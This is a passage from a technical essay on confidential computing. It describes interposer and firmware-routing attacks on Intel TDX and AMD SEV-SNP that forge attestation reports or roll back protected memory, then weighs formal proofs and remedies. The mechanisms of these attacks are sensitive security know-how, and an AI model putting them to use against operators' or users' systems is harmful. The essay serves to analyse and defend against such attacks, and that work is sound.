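These results don't yet show that a hypervisor can be verified cheaply. In Kan's experiment, people had already chosen the definitions and stated the lemmas. Human proofs of many of the lemmas were also public, so the model may have seen some in training. The number of lemmas proved can't be used to estimate the cost of verifying a new system. AutoCorrode includes an experimental plugin that lets AI agents work in Isabelle, which suggests that AWS is interested in using AI for proofs, but doesn't show that AI wrote any of the engine's proof.

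If proofs become easy to produce, more of the work will be in deciding what to prove. *Pre-QED* (2026) points out that OSS-Verify, a system that has agents verify open-source libraries, takes its specifications from existing test programs. Each program makes its calls in one order, and the proof covers only that order. This would be a serious weakness for a hypervisor, because an attacker can choose a different one. To exploit the flaw that let it swap a Realm's memory in Arm's prototype, a hypervisor had to create two data pages for the same address. Someone writing a test program for normal use would have no reason to include that.

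## October 2025 to November 2026: attacks that alter protected memory or forge reports

The proofs described so far assume that after the firmware writes a value to private memory, the next read returns it. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers violated this assumption on Intel and AMD servers, using either a cheap circuit board or software alone. Several of their attacks also produced validly signed attestation reports for software that the machine was not running.

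### How encrypted memory can be out of date

A server processor encrypts each block of a confidential VM's memory roughly like this:

C = E(K, a, P)

P is the data, a is its physical address, K is the key, and C is the ciphertext that the memory modules store. None of the inputs records when the write happened.

Suppose the clinic's VM stores the number of password attempts a user has left. The number is 5, and its ciphertext is 9F. The user guesses wrong, the VM writes 4, and the ciphertext becomes C2. An attacker who can put 9F back gives the user another guess, because 9F still decrypts to 5. Memory freshness would prevent this. An attacker who can only watch the memory can still tell that the number is 5 again if 9F reappears at that address.

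Intel's servers can optionally check each line of memory against a stored 28-bit tag, which depends on the ciphertext, the address, the VM's key and a mark of ownership (Intel, 2025). An attacker who changes the ciphertext at random has about a one in 268 million chance of matching the tag. But none of the tag's inputs changes with time, so an attacker who restores both an old ciphertext and its tag passes the check. Intel calls the TDX mode with these tags cryptographic integrity and the mode without them logical integrity.

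To detect old data, the processor needs counters that go up with every write. The chip can't hold them all, and if they sit in ordinary memory, an attacker can restore the old counter along with the old data. The usual solution is a tree, in which each group of counters has its own tag and counter, up to a root on the chip. With 64-byte lines and eight branches at each node, a tree over 512 MB has 8 levels and a tree over 1 TB has 12. A read may have to check several levels.

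The first SGX processors had this kind of protection. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, write that Intel removed it when moving SGX to servers, where it wanted to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. SEV-SNP doesn't have it either, and its page-ownership table can't protect the wires between the processor and the memory modules.

### Attacks that need a visit to the machine

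Three attacks prepared the ground:

- BadRAM (2024) altered the configuration chip on a memory module, and heise online's *BadRAM* reported that it gave attackers more options on AMD's server processors than on Intel's.
- Battering RAM (October 2025) used an interposer, a small board between the processor and a memory module, to redirect protected addresses on older DDR4 servers with SGX or SEV-SNP, as The Hacker News (2025) reported.
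- WireTap (September 2025) recovered a signing key for SGX reports from a DDR4 server in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs.

Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on both BadRAM and Battering RAM, says the later attack shows that the underlying hardware remains exposed. The Battering RAM interposer cost less than 50 euros.

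#### TEE.fail: a stolen attestation key

TEE.fail, published in October 2025, extended this work to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Its interposer reads memory traffic without changing it. The attackers control the server's software, so they can make an enclave repeat an operation while they record the ciphertext. Because equal values at the same address give equal ciphertexts, they can work out which values a signing program used and derive its secret key from them.

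On Intel machines, Chuang and colleagues recovered the key that certifies a platform's attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. With it, they could sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. One forged TDX report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. The machine they attacked had all of Intel's updates, so even a careful verifier had no reason to distrust it.

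On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the attack recovered a signing key from a program inside a confidential VM, not the platform's attestation key. The program used OpenSSL code that takes the same time to run whatever the secret is, which defends against timing attacks but not against an attacker who recognises repeated ciphertexts. AMD's newer option to hide ciphertext from the hypervisor didn't help either, because the interposer reads it directly from the memory bus.

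For GPU workloads, the link between the CPU's evidence and the GPU's depends on an honest CPU report, so the stolen Intel key breaks that link. A dishonest AI provider could run everything on an unprotected server, forge the TDX report and use a GPU report from a genuine H100 somewhere else. Chuang and colleagues did this without compromising the GPU's security or stealing a key from NVIDIA. They used applications built on dstack, a deployment tool from Phala, including a chat interface for a language model. The applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

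Intel listed its 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as the affected DDR5 platforms. In its *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors.

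#### DDRop: writes that disappear

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) moves from observing memory to altering its contents. Its interposer, built from $159 of parts, drops chosen writes without the processor detecting it, so the old data stays in place and decrypts normally. An attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access, once, to install the board.

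The attack works against TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX, with the most serious results on TDX. When Intel's TDX module sets up a new page table, it first fills it with empty entries. If that write is lost, the page keeps whatever the attacker left there, and the attacker's own VM can then reach any physical address. In TDX's default logical integrity mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to switch another customer's VM into debug mode and copy its memory in plaintext. They then restored the original settings, so the victim's attestation looked unchanged.

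They also changed the launch measurement of a VM they had started themselves. The TDX module then signed a report that described a trusted workload, although the VM was running something else. This forgery works even in the optional cryptographic integrity mode, because the attacker's VM and its records share one key, so the tags match. The mode therefore protects a running VM from its neighbours, but doesn't protect a new client who relies on a report to decide whether to send data.

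DDRop was the first attack to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The researchers told Intel and AMD before publishing. Both companies' stated policies place physical interposers out of scope.

### Attacks by the host's software alone

A series of attacks on AMD processors has compromised SEV-SNP without anyone opening the server. *CacheWarp* (2024) demonstrated a software attack that returns a guest's memory to an earlier state. In October 2025, AMD released fixes for RMPocalypse, an attack in which a single write to the page-ownership table during SEV-SNP startup compromises the whole table (The Hacker News, 2025).

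Most of the 2026 attacks exploit AMD's Infinity Fabric, the network inside the processor that carries data between the cores, the memory, attached devices and the security processor. The security processor fills in the ownership table at start-up and keeps each VM's measurement and settings. It relies on the fabric to deliver what it writes. But the motherboard's firmware and the hypervisor can change some of the fabric's settings, and AMD's threat model treats both as hostile.

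In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) used malicious motherboard firmware to misdirect the security processor's writes. Start-up appeared to succeed, but the ownership table was missing protections, so the hypervisor could overwrite data that the table normally guards.

One target was the debug setting, which the attackers could change after a customer had checked it. The setting is encrypted, so the attackers can't simply write "on". They overwrite its ciphertext, which decrypts to a random bit, and try again if the bit is wrong. Each attempt has a one in two chance, so the expected number is

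1 × ½ + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ⅛ + … = 2

In 1,006 experiments, Schlüter and colleagues needed 1.97 attempts on average, and the whole attack took about 1.6 milliseconds. They could also copy the measurement of a harmless VM into the record of a malicious one, and the security processor signed it every time.

The same group at ETH Zurich published two further attacks. *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the security processor change protected hardware settings on the hypervisor's behalf. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the security processor use old values from memory instead of newer data in the main cores' caches. Both attacks enabled debugging and forged attestation reports.

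In November 2026, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) described two more attacks. Mior diverts the security processor's start-up writes to the memory of a graphics card that the attackers control. It switched on debugging in all 1,000 attempts and also forged reports. Skyfall, from a team at ETH Zurich and Google, leaks data instead of changing it. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a VM fail to start, the processor leaves part of the VM's saved state in a cache, and the hypervisor can recover it through small differences in timing. The team recovered register values and a disk-encryption key, but to get the key, they modified the test VM to pause at a convenient moment.

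| Attack | Guarantee that failed | Access needed besides the hypervisor | Tested on | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Memory integrity, honest reports | Motherboard firmware | An EPYC server | Acknowledged the flaw; a fix exists |
| BreakFAST (May 2026) | Memory integrity, honest reports | None | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Accepted it as in scope, issued an advisory |
| Staleus (August 2026) | Freshness for the security processor, honest reports | None | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Accepted it as in scope, issued an advisory |
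| Mior (November 2026) | Memory integrity, honest reports | Motherboard firmware and a device such as a graphics card | One Zen 5 processor | Firmware dated August; platform firmware due in December |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | Confidentiality | None | EPYC processors | Microcode dated August; platform firmware due in November |

Mior's team thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be vulnerable, but had no machine on which it could test them.

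AMD had published enough source code and documentation for outsiders to find mistakes. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine Intel too, but its checks are proprietary and undocumented, so the focus on AMD doesn't show that Intel's internal routing is safer. Staleus doesn't apply to TDX or Arm's CCA, because neither uses a separate security processor in the same way.

### What GPU Rowhammer shows about data-centre GPUs

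Rowhammer flips bits in memory by rapidly and repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. A flipped bit could change a model's weights without any direct write to them. Manufacturers recommend error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair small errors.

*Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) reports that an attack called GPUThor casts doubt on this advice for NVIDIA's workstation GPUs. This is a reason not to treat error correction as a security guarantee, but it doesn't show that the attack works against an H100 or a data-centre Blackwell GPU in confidential mode. Those GPUs may use different memory and need separate testing. An attacker would also have to trigger the repeated memory accesses that Rowhammer requires. GPU-CC blocks the host from the protected region, so the most likely route is a malicious program on the same GPU.

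A Rowhammer attack alters memory without performing a forbidden write. If someone were to make one work on an H100, it could change the model's weights even though a proof of the GPU's firewall would still hold.

### Would a proof have prevented these attacks?

Fabricked had two causes, and a proof could easily have caught only the first. The security processor's firmware failed to check that the motherboard firmware had locked the routing settings, and a proof could have required that check. The second cause was that the fabric didn't behave as Schlüter and colleagues expected from its documentation. When the security processor wrote to main memory, the fabric first applied the rules for attached devices, which an attacker could change. A researcher who modeled the fabric from its documentation would have assumed the opposite, and the resulting proof wouldn't have applied to the real hardware.

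| Attack | Where the failure lay | Would a proof have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Missing firmware check; false assumption about routing | Yes, if its model included the routing settings |
| BreakFAST | Security processor used more privilege than it needed; corrupted routing | Yes, if the proof limited those privileges and modelled routing |
| Mior | Start-up of the ownership table, which AMD addressed in firmware | Perhaps, with a model of the routing settings |
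| Staleus | False assumption that all parts of the chip see the same memory | Only with a model of the caches and the setting that controls them |
| Skyfall | False assumption that no readable data stays behind | Only with a model of timing and leftover state |
| TEE.fail | Attacker excluded by the threat model | No |
| DDRop | Attacker excluded by the threat model | No |

In the University of Florida's model of SEV, published in June 2026, a solver confirmed that the processor encrypts a VM's registers whenever the VM stops running. Skyfall still recovered saved register values because a copy remained in a cache. The model doesn't include that cache, so the two results don't contradict each other. VeriSMo's theorem about private memory has a similar limit, because it holds only if the machine's ownership table works as AMD's manual describes.

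*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, a summary of the ETH Zurich group's work, argues that the fabric's settings are too complex for exhaustive testing or formal verification at scale. That may be true of the whole fabric, but verifying part of it would still help AMD. It would be useful to prove that the firmware never enables SEV-SNP unless it has locked the routing settings and then checked where the ownership table's writes will go. AMD has published the source of some versions of this firmware, so outsiders could attempt part of the proof. Identifying which settings matter before an attacker does is harder.

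In DDRop, the TDX module's code correctly writes the empty entries, so a proof about that code would pass. If the proof's model let memory return any earlier value, the proof would fail. The failure would show Intel which steps depend on memory freshness, but it would not provide that freshness. Protocol analysis helps even less, since analyses in ProVerif and Tamarin assume that the hardware measures software correctly. DDRop and the routing attacks that forge reports need no stolen key because they get the genuine signer to sign a false measurement.

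### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD have a reasonable case for excluding interposers from their threat models. They stated the exclusion before these attacks, and customers can read it before they buy. Protecting against every physical attack would make systems slower and use more memory, while many customers mainly want protection from other tenants and hypervisor bugs. Large data centres also have guards, cameras and biometric locks. The Ritual engineer, who is critical of TEEs in other respects, calls this security substantial and points out that a stranger can't walk into Google's building with an interposer.

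The argument is weaker when the operator is the party that needs watching. A company that tells its users "even we can't read your prompts" is using attestation to prove something about its own conduct. But that company, or the cloud provider it rents from, controls access to the building and employs the guards, so the guards don't protect users from it. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and government orders as ways an attacker could get physical access.

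*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* adds that a secret government demand would probably go to the provider's legal department and not involve an interposer. In 2023, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which can forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying that trying to remove the host from the trust boundary is a mistake. She thinks the technology is meant to make compelled disclosure too expensive.

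That is a more modest promise than many AI services make, and current hardware supports it better. Manufacturers are entitled to define what they sell, and they never promised that TDX or SEV-SNP would protect against a service's own staff in the machine room. A service that runs on either one therefore can't use the hardware's attestation to promise that protection. AMD did accept the software attacks BreakFAST and Staleus as in scope, since the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware are explicitly untrusted under its threat model.

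### What the remedies would stop

| Remedy | TEE.fail | DDRop | AMD routing attacks | Skyfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware and microcode updates | Can't change the memory encryption | Can't add freshness to the encryption | Yes, once installed | Yes, once installed |
| Revoking a stolen key | Yes, if someone discovers the theft | No stolen key | No stolen key | Only for keys it exposed |
| Proof of the machine's location | Yes, if the site is secure | Yes, if the site is secure | No | No |
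| Separate cores | No | No | No | Probably |
| Memory freshness | Only if the encryption also changes with each write | Yes | No | No |

#### Fixes and revocation

A fix protects a remote customer only if the customer can tell that the operator installed it. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a recovery process in which Intel releases new signed components, operators deploy them, and relying parties use attestation to check the deployment. AMD's certificates are specific to a firmware version, so a verifier can refuse reports from versions older than a fix. This works only if the fix changes a version number that the report contains. For Mior and Skyfall, AMD planned to send platform firmware to server makers months after the date it gave for the first fixes, and customers then had to wait for those companies to release BIOS updates. Some servers were probably still vulnerable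 when the attacks became public.

Schlüter and colleagues point out that disclosing flaws is awkward in confidential computing. Researchers normally tell cloud providers about a flaw before the public so that the providers can install the fix. But in confidential computing the provider is also the suspected attacker, and it learns of the flaw before its customers do.

Once a stolen attestation key is revoked, verifiers reject its certificate, but someone first has to notice the theft. TEE.fail can leave no trace in the reports, since a forged report from a fully updated machine looks like any other. The thief can also buy another server and repeat the attack. Intel lets owners reset an SGX platform to give it a new identity, which helps an honest owner recover, but a dishonest owner has no reason to reset it.

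#### Evidence of where the machine is

A TDX report identifies a genuine Intel processor but doesn't show whether that processor is in a guarded data centre or a basement. The Ritual engineer gives the example of Google Cloud, which publishes its VM firmware, so anyone with a TDX machine can run it at home and get a report that looks as if it came from Google.

In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) add a second signature, from a TPM in the host machine. The cloud provider certifies that this TPM belongs to a machine in its data centre. The TPM and the TDX hardware both record measurements of the same VM as it starts. A verifier checks that the two sets of signed measurements match, which should stop an attacker from combining a TPM in Google's data centre with a TDX report from elsewhere. The team built a prototype on Google's bare-metal servers and proved, in a mathematical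 model, that the design behaves like an ideal TEE that reports its location, even if the host's software is hostile.

The proof assumes that the provider guards its machines and certifies only TPMs in secure places. Rezabek and colleagues justify this by arguing that a provider that physically attacked its own customers would ruin its reputation. The evidence is useful to a clinic that distrusts an AI start-up renting servers from Google, because the clinic can trust Google instead. But if the AI service runs in its own data centre, the evidence comes from the party the clinic was trying not to trust. The design also needs measurements that a VM can add to while it runs, which SEV-SNP doesn't offer.

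An alliance of companies also uses the name Proof of Cloud. When the Ritual engineer reviewed it in 2026, people were checking individual machines by hand, and the version with cryptographic evidence was not in use. The alliance's public register could not yet be searched. Intel has specified a simpler alternative called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular machine. The tools for it had not shipped, and AMD had announced no equivalent. Chuang and colleagues also suggest that users keep a list of individual processors they trust, which is similar to Meta's log of authorised machines.

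#### Separate cores

Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2023), in *Core slicing*, propose giving each customer fixed processor cores, memory and devices, with no hypervisor on those cores. They observe that Amazon and Microsoft already assign whole cores to most VMs, so the hypervisor mainly keeps customers apart. In their design, small hardware registers keep customers apart instead. The manager that assigns cores runs elsewhere, and the hardware resets a core before its next use.

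This design removes leaks that depend on sharing a core, probably including Skyfall. It should also help against attacks such as StackWarp, in which Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues use software to alter an SEV-SNP VM's stack pointer, the register that tracks a program's working memory. *StackWarp* shows that sharing a core can endanger integrity as well as secrecy. Leaks between different cores would remain. The design also needs new hardware. The team's RISC-V prototype isolates its guests, but the x86 prototype only measures speed.

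#### Freshness in the hardware

A counter tree would stop DDRop. When the interposer discards a write, the counter on the chip still advances, so the old data no longer matches it. If the processor also used the counter in the encryption, the same value would produce a different ciphertext each time, and TEE.fail could no longer rely on repeated ciphertexts. Intel's cryptographic integrity mode provides neither protection. Chuang and colleagues say that combining these protections with terabytes of memory needs more research, and owners of current servers would have to replace their processors to get them.

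Even a perfect freshness check in the memory controller would not have stopped Fabricked, because the security processor's write never reached the memory. The counter for that address therefore never changed, and the old contents were still the latest the memory controller had received.
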